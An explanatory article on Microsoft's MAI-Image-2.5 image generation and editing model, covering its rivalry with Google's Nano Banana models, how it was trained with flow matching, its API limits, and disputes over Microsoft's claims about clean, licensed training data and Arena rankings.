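# MAI-Image-2.5: Microsoft's image model and its rivalry with Google's Nano Banana

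## The June 2026 launch and the two families of image models

MAI-Image-2.5 is an AI model that generates and edits images. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, launched it on 2 June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. It also launched a faster and cheaper variant, MAI-Image-2.5 Flash. The press tended to present MAI-Image-2.5 as an answer to Google's Nano Banana image models. Ubergizmo's *Microsoft Launches New AI To Rival Google Nano Banana In Image Generation* (2026) is a typical headline.

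The two image models belonged to a batch of seven that Microsoft (2026) introduced in a single keynote speech. The other five were MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model; MAI-Code-1-Flash, for programming; MAI-Transcribe-1.5, which turns speech into text; and MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash, which turn text into speech. Seven is a slightly generous count. Some of the models are variants of the same base, as Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* pointed out, and MAI-Voice-2-Flash was not out yet: Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, the launch post, marked it as "coming soon". (Microsoft announced a different set of seven in November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026), so the phrase "seven MAI models" can refer to either event.)

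Microsoft recommended MAI-Image-2.5 for work where fidelity matters most, and Flash for making pictures quickly and in bulk. Developers could use both through Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud service for AI models, and anyone could try them on the MAI Playground website. Microsoft was also adding MAI-Image-2.5 to PowerPoint and OneDrive.

### Making a picture and changing one

Text-to-image generation makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. If a user types "a red bicycle against a brick wall", the model fills in the light, the camera angle and everything else the prompt left open. In image editing, which developers also call image-to-image, the user supplies an existing picture and an instruction, such as "make the bicycle blue", and gets back a changed version.

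MAI-Image-2.5 both generates images from text and edits existing ones, and skill at the first doesn't guarantee skill at the second. Many different pictures would satisfy a prompt for a bicycle against a brick wall, because the prompt leaves most details open. If a user then asks for the bicycle to be blue, the wall, shadows and framing have to stay as they were. The model can fail by not making the change, or by making it and spoiling something else.

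When Google released the first Nano Banana, its developers Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* that keeping a character or object looking the same across several prompts and edits was a "fundamental challenge". Their examples of local edits included removing a stain from a T-shirt, blurring a background and taking a whole person out of a photograph. Leaving the rest of the photograph alone is harder than it sounds when a person is removed, because the model has to invent whatever stood behind them and match it to surroundings that it may not change. Adding an object raises a similar problem. In Microsoft's example, from *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, the added object needs the right perspective and shadows for the scene.

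OpenAI's image model of April 2026 could redo the whole picture when a user wanted to change one part, and sometimes shifted the main subject, according to an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026). The article also discussed repeated edits. People rarely stop at one change, and if each round damages the picture a little, the damage adds up. The model led the public rankings in the spring, which suggests that a high rank does not guarantee clean local edits.

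Those rankings come mostly from Arena, a public site formerly called LMArena, where visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena keeps separate leaderboards for generation and editing. At launch, MAI-Image-2.5 ranked third for generation and second for editing.

### Microsoft AI and the MAI-Image line

Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI (Constellation Research, *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*) and a co-founder of DeepMind (Blockchain News, April 2026). DeepMind is now Google's AI research arm and develops the Nano Banana models, so Suleyman is competing with a laboratory he helped to start.

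Microsoft came late to building its own image models. It had no obvious need for them at first, because it was OpenAI's largest investor and already used OpenAI's models to generate images in its products. By autumn 2025 Microsoft wanted more distance from OpenAI, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft’s In-House AI Image Generator Receives High Marks* (2025). It had released an in-house speech model and a text model that August, and its third in-house model was an image model.

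Microsoft announced that model, MAI-Image-1, on 13 October 2025. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Image-1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) described it as the company's first image generation model developed entirely in-house, and stressed realistic lighting, landscapes and speed. It ranked ninth among text-to-image models at the time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its first in-house image generation model, MAI-Image-1*. On 4 November it was added to Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's picture-making tool, alongside two OpenAI models, DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o.

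MAI-Image-2 followed on 19 March 2026, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026). (A model card is a developer's summary of what a model is, how to use it and how it performed in tests.) Microsoft had consulted photographers, designers and other visual artists, and its *Introducing MAI Image 2* emphasised natural light, accurate skin tones and legible lettering inside pictures. Microsoft also advertised third place on Arena, though that ranking was of model families, which group each developer's related models together. More importantly, MAI-Image-2 accepted only text, so users could not give it a photograph and ask for a change.

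Less than a month later, on 14 April, Microsoft released MAI-Image-2-Efficient, a version of the same model that ran 22% faster and cost about 41% less. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026), it also accepted only text as input. Microsoft now had one model for finished work and a cheaper one for product shots, advertisements and other jobs that need many pictures, a pattern it repeated in June with Flash. VentureBeat saw the release as the clearest sign yet that Microsoft was serious about AI that doesn't depend on OpenAI. The speed tests in Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) already included both of the Google image models used in the June comparisons.

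Microsoft first showed MAI-Image-2.5 to the public on 26 May 2026, a week before Build, in a preview on Arena. Its announcement, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026), described it as an image generator with sharper words on posters, better product shots and closer attention to instructions, and did not mention editing. On 2 June Microsoft shifted its emphasis to editing. Its *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "rebuilt from the ground up for multimodal editing workflows", where "multimodal" means that the model accepts more than one kind of input, in this case text and images.

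MAI-Image-2.5 was the first model in the MAI-Image line to do the kind of work that had made Nano Banana famous, and it came less than eight months after MAI-Image-1.

Microsoft's models also improved steadily at generating images. In the same card, Microsoft published Elo scores for all three main models. These ratings are calculated from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and a higher score means that a model wins more often. The overall score rose from 1093 for MAI-Image-1 to 1190 for MAI-Image-2 and 1254 for MAI-Image-2.5. The largest gain was in rendering text, from 1069 to 1278, and the smallest was in photorealistic and cinematic pictures, where Microsoft's models had been comparatively strong from the start. The scores do not measure progress at editing, for which the earlier models provide no baseline.

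### Google's names

Google gives each of its image models a technical name under its Gemini family of AI models and a nickname that nearly everybody uses. Three of these models matter for the June launch.

| Nickname | Gemini name | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26 August 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 |

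Google's own posts confirm the first and last dates. Two posts cover the first Nano Banana: the one by Fortin and colleagues, and *Building next-gen visuals with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* (de Guerre, 2025), which is for business customers. For the middle model, Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* gives the Gemini name, and *The latest AI news we announced in November* (Google, 2025) confirms the month. The exact day comes from Android Authority (2025), which covered the release on 20 November.

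The numbering is misleading because Nano Banana 2 came out after Nano Banana Pro but is the successor to the first Nano Banana. Nano Banana 2 and the first Nano Banana are both "Flash" models, Google's label for its quick, economical ones, while "Pro" is its label for the heavier ones. Raisinghani (2026) said in *Nano Banana 2* that the new model brought many of Pro's abilities to Flash speed, but still recommended Pro for tasks that need the greatest fidelity and factual accuracy. At the same time, Google made Nano Banana 2 the default in its Gemini app, where paying subscribers could switch back to Pro for specialised work. A company claiming to have beaten "Google's image model" can therefore reasonably choose either Nano Banana 2 or Pro for the comparison.

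Microsoft compared MAI-Image-2.5 with Nano Banana 2 in the keynote, while Suleyman wrote in his post that Microsoft's model had passed Nano Banana Pro. Which Google model Microsoft chose for comparison hardly mattered for editing that day, since Arena's editing scores for the two were one point apart.

In articles from autumn 2025, "Nano Banana 2" probably means Nano Banana Pro. BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* recounted that people who tried Pro in anonymous tests before its release knew it by that name. In Microsoft's launch post, a footnote mark directly follows "Nano Banana 2", which makes the name look like "Nano Banana 2.1", a model Google did not release until October 2026.

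The name Nano Banana began on Arena, where developers often submit unfinished models under codenames so that voters can't tell whose work they are judging. According to Google's *How Nano Banana got its name*, a colleague messaged the product manager Naina Raisinghani at 2:30 in the morning asking for a codename, and Raisinghani suggested a variation on her own nickname. Google kept the name after the model became popular.

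### Why Nano Banana became the yardstick

The first version of Nano Banana drew more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, and tbreak, citing PCMag, later put the number of pictures made with the tool at over 5 billion. The Decoder's *Google's "Nano Banana" owes its odd name to a project manager* reports that the model reached the top of Arena's voter-based rankings within days.

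Nano Banana probably became the standard comparison for editing because of how people used it as well as its popularity. They restored old family photographs and turned pictures of themselves into toy figurines, both of which start with a picture the user already has and cares about. When Google released the model, SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model* (2025) described its main attraction as the ability to add, change or remove things in a photo while keeping the composition, objects and people intact. For many users, this was likely the first time ordinary written instructions had worked well enough on their own photos to be worth the trouble.

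Nano Banana Pro led image generation rankings in November 2025, and OpenAI rushed out GPT Image 1.5 in December after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that catching up with Google was a "code red". Even earlier, BGR's *Microsoft AI Unveils Its Own Image Generator, Says It's Faster Than Rivals* had compared the newly announced MAI-Image-1 with Nano Banana, although Microsoft's model could not yet edit images. By June 2026, it would have been odd to launch an image editor without mentioning Google's.

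### The third competitor

The rivalry between Microsoft and Google leaves out OpenAI, which had the top-ranked model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, according to same-day coverage by Willison (2026), in *Where’s the raccoon with the ham radio?*, and Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). Within 12 hours, its underlying model, GPT-Image-2, was first in every category of Arena's image rankings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. It scored 242 points above the runner-up, Nano Banana 2, which The Next Web called the largest lead in the leaderboard's history.

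So OpenAI held first place for editing when Microsoft advertised second place six weeks later. Microsoft put "No. 2" in the title of its launch post, but it chose its comparisons with some care. It said there that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which dated from December.

News coverage varied in how much of this it conveyed. After the May preview, The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* placed the model level with Google's and "a clear step behind" OpenAI's. The headline of the same outlet's conference report, *Build 2026*, said that Microsoft "tops Google in image generation", and the article mentioned only further down that GPT-Image-2 was in first place. The headline had Microsoft and Google in the right order, but people who read only that would not have learned that OpenAI was ahead of both.

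## How MAI-Image-2.5 was trained and how it makes and edits images

Microsoft has disclosed the size, training method and limits of MAI-Image-2.5, but not the full details of how it was built. In the model card, Microsoft describes it as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in steps. It has 20 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, not counting the "embedding" parameters that convert words into numbers. It accepts up to 32K tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. Its images can have up to 1,048,576 pixels, the number in a 1024 × 1024 square.

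Training began on 17 April 2026, and Microsoft put a preview on Arena 39 days later. On launch day the card still gave the end date of training as "Ongoing", but customers were probably using a model that didn't change. Microsoft lists a fixed version dated 2 June in its Foundry documentation, and its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) says the model does not keep learning from new data in production.

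More likely, Microsoft released a snapshot and kept training. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026), for the costlier variant that followed in July, lists the same start date and the same 20 billion parameters. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), for the next model in the line, lists them too and gives 22 July as the end of training. If all three models came from a single run, Microsoft took MAI-Image-2.5 from it fifty days before it ended.

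### From noise to a picture

According to the model card, MAI-Image-2.5 was trained with flow matching, in which the model learns the direction that carries noise towards a real image. This section explains the standard form, which uses straight lines from noise to image. Microsoft's version may differ in ways the company hasn't published.

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in each colour. A full-size picture from MAI-Image-2.5 needs about 3.1 million of them. Noise is a list of the same length filled with random numbers. Flow matching draws a straight line from the noise to the picture:

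```
x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image
```

Here t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the formula gives pure noise, at t = 1 it gives the finished picture, and in between it gives a blend of the two. As t rises, every number in the list moves at a constant rate, its velocity:

```
velocity = image − noise
```

During training, the model practises predicting this velocity. Each round of practice goes as follows:

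1. The training program picks a picture and its caption, a list of random noise and a random value of t.
2. It blends the picture and the noise according to the first formula.
3. The model receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and predicts the velocity.
4. The program compares the prediction with the true velocity and adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller.

The measure of error, or loss, is the square of the difference, averaged over all the numbers in the picture:

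```
loss = (predicted velocity − (image − noise))²
```

For example, a pixel whose value is 1.0 in the noise and 0.2 in the picture has a true velocity of 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Halfway along the line, at t = 0.5, its blended value is 0.6. If the model receives 0.6 and predicts a velocity of −0.7, it is off by 0.1, and the squared error is 0.01.

The finished model starts with only noise and a prompt. It predicts a velocity for each pixel, changes the pixel's value slightly in that direction, and then predicts again from the new values. Suppose a pixel starts at 1.0, and the model takes four steps of 0.25 and predicts a velocity of −0.8 each time. Each step changes the pixel by 0.25 × −0.8 = −0.2, so its value goes from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and finally 0.2, its value in the completed picture.

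In this example, a single long step would have worked just as well. Real models need several because at the start the noise could still turn into many different pictures. Suppose two kinds of picture fit the prompt equally well, and our pixel is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. The true velocity is then either −0.8 or −0.4, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is their average, −0.6. One long step would take the pixel to 0.4, which is wrong for both pictures. Across a whole image, this averaging looks like blur. With short steps, the partly formed picture starts to resemble one kind more than the other, and later predictions move it further toward that kind.

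More steps therefore tend to give a better picture but take longer. Microsoft hasn't published how many steps MAI-Image-2.5 takes, or whether Flash is faster because it takes fewer. It also hasn't said what kind of neural network makes the predictions, or whether the model works directly on pixels or on a compressed version of the picture, which many image models use to reduce computation.

### Changing a picture that already exists

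Flow matching can also handle edits if the model gets the source picture as an extra input. Developers usually train on examples that each contain a source picture, an instruction, and the picture that should result. As before, the program blends noise with the resulting picture, but it now gives the model the source picture and the instruction along with the blend. The loss formula stays the same.

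This explains why editing models sometimes alter things the user didn't ask them to change. If a user asks the model to turn a red bicycle blue, it starts from fresh noise and redraws the whole picture, including the brick wall behind the bicycle. The wall stays the same only if the model has learned to copy it accurately from the source image.

Small copying errors can also add up over repeated edits. Suppose a pixel in the wall has a value of 0.20 and starts from noise of 1.0, so the right velocity is −0.80. If the model predicts −0.79 at every step, the pixel ends at 0.21, a change too small to notice. But a user who wants another edit will normally start from that result, so the model now has to copy 0.21. After ten edits with the same error, the pixel reaches 0.30, which might well be visible. Random errors partly cancel out over many edits, but a consistent one, such as a slight warming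 of the colours, keeps growing. Models that work on compressed pictures can also lose some small print or skin texture each time they compress and restore the image.

Developers have ways to help preserve the rest of a picture. They can start from a half-noised copy of the source instead of pure noise, which for the pixel above would mean starting at 0.60. This keeps more of the original layout but makes big changes harder. They can also use a mask, which marks the area to change, and have ordinary software copy the original pixels back everywhere else. This guarantees that the wall stays the same, but it can leave a visible seam. A mask also works badly when an edit should affect other parts of the picture. For example, removing a lamp should also remove its glow from the wall.

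Microsoft hasn't said which of these general techniques MAI-Image-2.5 uses, but it has made claims about the results. In the launch post, it says the model can replace an object, update lettering or remove motion blur "without changing the rest of the image", and in the card it adds that pictures stay consistent over repeated edits. Microsoft's developer documentation lists no way to supply a mask with an edit, so it appears that the model has to work out from the instruction alone what to leave untouched, and that developers can't force it to preserve a particular area.

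Microsoft says it "rebuilt" the model "from the ground up" for editing, and there is some support for this. The training run began after Microsoft had finished MAI-Image-2, and the card lists no other model that MAI-Image-2.5 depends on. But the basic approach didn't change. According to its card, MAI-Image-2 was also a diffusion model with a flow-matching loss and the same 32K context, and it had between 10 billion and 50 billion parameters. The clearest difference is that the new model accepts images as input. Microsoft also uses "rebuilt from the ground up" in the cards for the Pro variant and MAI-Image-2.6, so the phrase looks more like boilerplate than a precise account of what the engineers did.

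Microsoft hasn't explained how the model learned to edit, which is a more important gap because editing was the main selling point in June. The card describes the training data as pictures paired with detailed captions, which a model needs to generate images from text. It doesn't mention examples of pictures before and after a change, though Microsoft may well have used some.

### What developers send and what they get back

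Developers who use MAI-Image-2.5 through Foundry send one kind of request to generate a picture and another to edit one. Stripped of passwords and other routine parts, the two look like this:

```
POST /mai/v1/images/generations
  model:  my-deployment
  prompt: a red bicycle against a brick wall
  width:  1024
  height: 1024

POST /mai/v1/images/edits
  model:  my-deployment
  prompt: make the bicycle blue
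  image:  bicycle.png
```

The source picture for an edit must be a JPEG or PNG file, and both requests return a PNG.

Each side of a generated picture must be at least 768 pixels long, and the whole picture can contain at most 1,048,576 pixels. A picture 768 pixels high can therefore be at most 1365 pixels wide, a ratio of almost exactly 16:9. Anyone who needs a panorama or a long web banner has to crop it from a squarer picture.

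For edits, the cap on total pixels matters more. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has more than eleven times as many pixels as the largest picture the model can return, so the edited version loses most of the fine detail, however faithfully the model copies the unedited parts. Microsoft raised the cap to 2,359,296 pixels with MAI-Image-2.6 in August, but that is still about a fifth of the pixels in such a photograph.

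Microsoft also limited customers to between 2 requests a minute for MAI-Image-2.5 on the lowest paid tier and 12 on the highest, according to documentation that predates the Pro variant. Flash had the same limits, although Microsoft recommended it for making pictures in bulk. MAI-Image-2-Efficient, the cheap model from April, allowed up to 180 requests a minute. Customers could ask for higher limits, but by default the older model was much better suited to large jobs.

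Microsoft promised "production-ready image workflows" at launch. But three months later, in documentation dated 4 September, Microsoft (2026) still labelled MAI-Image-2.5 a preview, guaranteed no level of service for previews and advised against using them in production.

Microsoft's technical documents are inconsistent in places. The model card and the developer documentation both put the context length, the amount of input the model can take, at about 32,000 tokens. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5*, the entry in the Foundry catalogue, gives 131.072K, roughly four times as much. The lower figure is safer to rely on, since it appears in the instructions for writing requests. Few users will notice the difference, because 32,000 tokens is enough for a prompt of more than 20,000 English words. The size setting for edits is more likely to cause developers problems, because it appears in Microsoft's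 *MAI Image 2.5 (Private Preview)*, a notebook of sample code, but not in the main documentation's list of settings.

### More than a billion images

Most of what outsiders know about the training data comes from the data summary. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish one using an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that these summaries are meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

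In the summary, Microsoft reports training on more than a billion images, the highest of the template's three size ranges. For text, it selects the range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is too wide to give a useful estimate.

| Source | What Microsoft discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Images and their descriptions, gathered by Bingbot between February 2024 and May 2026 | The names of the websites |
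| Licensed collections | Images obtained through agreements with rightsholders | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private collections | Images and captions from third parties, under confidential agreements | Who supplied them |
| Wikipedia | Text and images | How much of either |
| Synthetic data | Captions written by AI models, and rendered 3D scenes | Which models wrote the captions, apart from GPT-4o |

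Bingbot, the crawler that indexes the web for Microsoft's search engine, gathers training data at the same time. It collects each image along with its "alt text", a short description for people who can't see the picture. Microsoft doesn't name the websites, but says the most heavily crawled are image hosts, blogs, social platforms, online shops and regional portals, with a handful of large social platforms and hosts dominating. Microsoft then filters the images for duplicates, watermarks, poor quality and unsafe content.

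The summary doesn't include the share of images from each source, so the licensed collections could supply most of the data or very little of it. That share is probably the most important missing number for judging Microsoft's statements about licensing.

All of the training text is in English, even though the crawled images come from many countries, including Japan, Germany, Russia and China. Microsoft presumably discarded or replaced the foreign alt text, since it says it extensively recaptioned images. Good captions are important in flow matching because the model learns the link between words and pictures from them. A model trained only on English captions could be weaker with prompts in other languages.

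Some of the synthetic data was meant to teach spelling. Microsoft used 3D software to render scenes containing words, such as billboards, so that the training images would include text whose correct spelling was already known. In Microsoft's own ratings, text rendering improved more than any other category from MAI-Image-2 to MAI-Image-2.5. But Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) describes the same technique, so the technique alone can't explain why the newer model spells better.

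The two summaries are nearly word-for-word identical, apart from the model's name and the dates of release, crawling and training. Microsoft kept 19 March 2026, the day MAI-Image-2 came out, as the "version" date of the newer summary. Because MAI-Image-2 couldn't edit images, a near-copy of its summary tells us little about how MAI-Image-2.5 learned to edit them.

Copying may also explain a disagreement about when the model reached Europe. The model card gives an EU release date of 2 June 2026, while the data summary has "Coming soon", the same words as in the summary for MAI-Image-2. The card is more likely to be right. Microsoft last updated the summary on 31 May, two days before the launch, and its early documentation for MAI-Image-2.5 includes West Europe and Sweden Central among the places where customers could run the model. (A data centre in Sweden doesn't prove that Microsoft was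 selling to Swedish customers, but it does point that way.)

### Which models the "clean data" claim covered

At Build, Suleyman cited the origin of Microsoft's training data as a reason for businesses to trust its models. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* interpreted this as an appeal to companies worried about copyright disputes over AI. Microsoft's statements differ on whether the claim applied to MAI-Image-2.5.

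According to Microsoft's transcript of the keynote, Suleyman said that MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model, had learned with "zero distillation" and had an "enterprise-grade, clean and commercially licenced data lineage". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model to give it some of the same abilities. Gizmodo reported the remark about data as referring to "MAI-Image-1", presumably by mistake, since the article goes straight on to discuss the data behind MAI-Thinking-1. It is therefore a misquotation to present the keynote remarks as a promise about Microsoft's image model.

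The launch post made claims about training that cover MAI-Image-2.5. In the 2 June version, which was about all seven models, Suleyman wrote that "all these models" had been built with zero distillation. He also wrote that Microsoft AI doesn't rely on "unlicensed or opaque data" and that its datasets are "clean and appropriately licensed".

Within a week Microsoft had changed some of them. In the version of 8 June, Suleyman no longer said that all the models had been built with zero distillation, and "We train from scratch" had become "We train our reasoning models from scratch". A new passage about all the models described their datasets as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade", with no mention of licences. But further down, the new version still included the denial that Microsoft relies on unlicensed data and a general statement that it doesn't distil from other laboratories.

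The data summary contradicts the denial. Microsoft licensed some of the images it used to train MAI-Image-2.5, but others came from a crawl of the public web, and putting a photograph on a public website doesn't license anyone to train on it. Microsoft could argue that "appropriately licensed" covers whatever the law lets it use without asking, but that would be a very generous reading of "licensed", and it still wouldn't make the statement about unlicensed data true.

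Calling the data "clean" is easier to defend if the word means filtered. Microsoft says it removes duplicates, watermarked pictures and unsafe material, and excludes websites on a US government list of markets notorious for piracy. This filtering doesn't give Microsoft permission from the people who made the remaining pictures. In the summary, Microsoft says the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, but it refers only to the private collections it obtained from third parties. That can't be the whole answer, because in most countries photographs are protected by copyright from the moment they are taken, and the crawl must have gathered many of them.

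The claim of zero distillation is harder to judge. Microsoft used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write captions for about 1,000 images. Strictly speaking, that is training on another laboratory's output, but it affects at most one image in a million. Microsoft mentions GPT-4o only as an example and doesn't give the more important figure, the total number of captions from other companies' models. It does say that its synthetic data came from open-source or licensed models. Captions also teach a model something different from what it would learn by copying a rival's images. Microsoft doesn't report training on images from another company's generator, but its description of the confidential collections is too vague to rule this out.

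Critics of the claim focused on MAI-Thinking-1. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, at first wondered whether Microsoft had built the first generally useful programming models without an unlicensed copy of the web. He corrected himself after finding in Microsoft's technical paper that the company had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion. It had also added 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Microsoft (2026) describes the data in that paper as a mixture of "publicly available and licensed" material, a much more modest claim than Suleyman made on stage.

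The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* extended the criticism to Microsoft's new models in general. It concluded that the company does what every other AI developer does while promoting its data as especially clean. The article's evidence came from the paper on MAI-Thinking-1 and didn't establish anything about the image model, but the data summary for MAI-Image-2.5 supports the same conclusion.

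Microsoft later softened its wording for MAI-Thinking-1 too. Willison had quoted "clean and commercially licensed data" from the launch announcement, but by 12 August, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) had "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" instead.

### Opt-outs and paywalls

Microsoft responds to concerns about its crawling by saying that website owners can refuse it. Its data summary says it excludes pages behind paywalls or passwords and sites that have opted out of AI training. Bingbot obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and finer controls within individual web pages. Microsoft has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on opt-outs. Microsoft's *Data for AI model development* sets out much the same policy for its AI models in general.

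These measures do protect a newspaper or picture agency that runs its own website, but they do much less for individuals. A photographer who posts pictures on a social platform can't control its robots.txt, and much of Microsoft's crawl comes from large social platforms. The Decoder also objected to the principle, comparing it to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in.

Another weakness is that opting out doesn't remove a website's pictures from a model Microsoft has already trained. Microsoft filtered its crawled data according to each site's robots.txt at the time it accessed the data for training, so a site that opts out today can only keep its pictures out of future models.

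Microsoft says in the summary that it did not train MAI-Image-2.5 on people's prompts or on data from its other products. Its general policy allows it to train some models on data from consumer services such as Copilot and Bing.

### How the disclosure compares

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, grades these data summaries using the method the two developed with Gahntz. Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for how useful its information is. The grades apply to the summaries, so a high one doesn't mean that a company trained its model lawfully or on good data.

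The AI Accountability Lab's most detailed assessment of a Microsoft image model is *MAI-Image-2* (2026), a 21 July evaluation of the summary for the earlier model. It gave the summary 70.12% for transparency, a C+, and 46.2% for usefulness, a D+. The summary got full marks for its answers about user data. Its section on web crawling scored 80% for transparency but only 40% for usefulness, which makes sense because Microsoft explains how its crawler behaves, but a photographer still can't find out whether it visited a particular site. The section on public datasets had the lowest transparency score, 30%.

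Microsoft reused nearly all of the text, so most of these criticisms should also apply to MAI-Image-2.5. The AI Accountability Lab has since given the newer summary the same two letter grades in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The table shows the Lab's grades for selected image models.

| Image model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
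| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | C+ | D+ |
| MAI-Image-2 | C+ | D+ |
| GPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Midjourney | D | D+ |

Microsoft's grades for MAI-Image-2.5 are the same as OpenAI's. Adobe got the same grade for transparency but a much higher one for usefulness, and Bria AI got higher grades for both. Microsoft's disclosure therefore doesn't stand out, though its talk of clean data might lead a customer to expect that it would. Its failure to name the websites it crawled is also typical. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries when the EU began to enforce the rule in August, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had listed the specific sites.

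The Lab found no summary for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, and lists it among the models that should have one. It graded the Gemini 3 Pro summary C+ and C, and complained that Google covers broad families of models in a single document, which makes it hard to tell what data went into any one of them.

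## Three views of what the launch showed

Apart from the argument over training data, there were three main views of the MAI-Image-2.5 launch. Microsoft said its model edited pictures better than Google's and cost less for its quality. Sceptics thought Microsoft had at best caught up with Google and was still well behind OpenAI. Others cared less about rank and thought Microsoft mainly needed an image model of its own, good enough to cut its costs and its reliance on OpenAI. These views can overlap, and by July Microsoft was citing the benefits of owning its model as well as its rankings.

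### Microsoft's case: better edits for the money

Suleyman claimed less in the keynote than much of the coverage did. According to Microsoft's transcript, he described MAI-Image-2.5 and Flash as "surpassing the score of Nano Banana 2 on image editing". A footnote cites Arena's leaderboard for edits to a single picture, so the claim doesn't cover jobs that combine several, such as putting a sofa from one photo into a room from another. The footnote also lists a score for MAI-Image-2.5 but none for Flash.

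Within those limits, Microsoft had a good case. Arena's votes are blind, so voters couldn't favour a famous name. Editing was also Microsoft's intended use for the model in OneDrive, its file storage service, where people want to remove distractions or tidy backgrounds in photos they already have. Microsoft said in its launch post that the model keeps a face recognisable when an edit changes the person's pose or expression. In the same post, Alex Atallah, chief executive of OpenRouter, called it "one of the strongest image models available today", though OpenRouter was offering the model to its own customers and so had a reason to praise it.

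The other half of the case was price. Suleyman promised "market-leading quality per dollar", and the launch post made much the same claim. According to the keynote's footnotes, Microsoft compared Arena scores for generation and editing with the estimated cost of 1,000 pictures. The comparison covered only Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, at their May 2026 prices.

Microsoft doesn't explain in its footnotes how it combined score and price, and the choice of method can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose one model scores 1400 and costs $40 per thousand pictures, while another scores 1200 and costs $20. Dividing score by price gives the cheaper model 60 points per dollar and the other 35, but voters would still prefer the more expensive one about three times in four. A better test is whether any competitor offers equal or higher quality for less money. If none does, Microsoft's claim is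 true in a way that is useful to buyers.

### How an editing result became a general one

Microsoft's announcement of the MAI-Image-2.5 preview on 26 May named no competitors and claimed only third place for text-to-image generation. The Decoder then reported the preview under a headline about Nano Banana 2. By 2 June Microsoft was naming Google's models, though not always the same one. News sites reworded its claims further, including the technology site Thurrott in *Build 2026: Microsoft Launches First Flagship Reasoning AI Model and More* (2026).

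| Where the claim appeared | Google model named | What it credited to MAI-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, keynote | Nano Banana 2 | A higher score on image editing |
| Microsoft, conference blog post | Nano Banana 2 | Third for text-to-image; second for image-to-image, ahead of Google |
| Suleyman, post on all seven models | Nano Banana Pro | A higher Arena score, with no task given |
| Ubergizmo, headline | Nano Banana | Rivalry "in image generation" |
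| Ubergizmo, article | Nano Banana 2 | Better image editing, but behind GPT-Image-2 |
| Thurrott, article | Nano Banana Pro | Higher quality on the "ELO benchmark" |
| The Decoder, headline | None, only "Google" | First of the two "in image generation" |
| The Decoder, article | The Nano Banana models | Second on a single "image benchmark", behind GPT-Image-2 |

Ubergizmo was the most careful of the three news sites. It claimed only a rivalry in its headline and credited Microsoft with a win only in editing. But it also called Nano Banana 2 the industry benchmark for realistic image generation, although GPT-Image-2 had taken first place in April.

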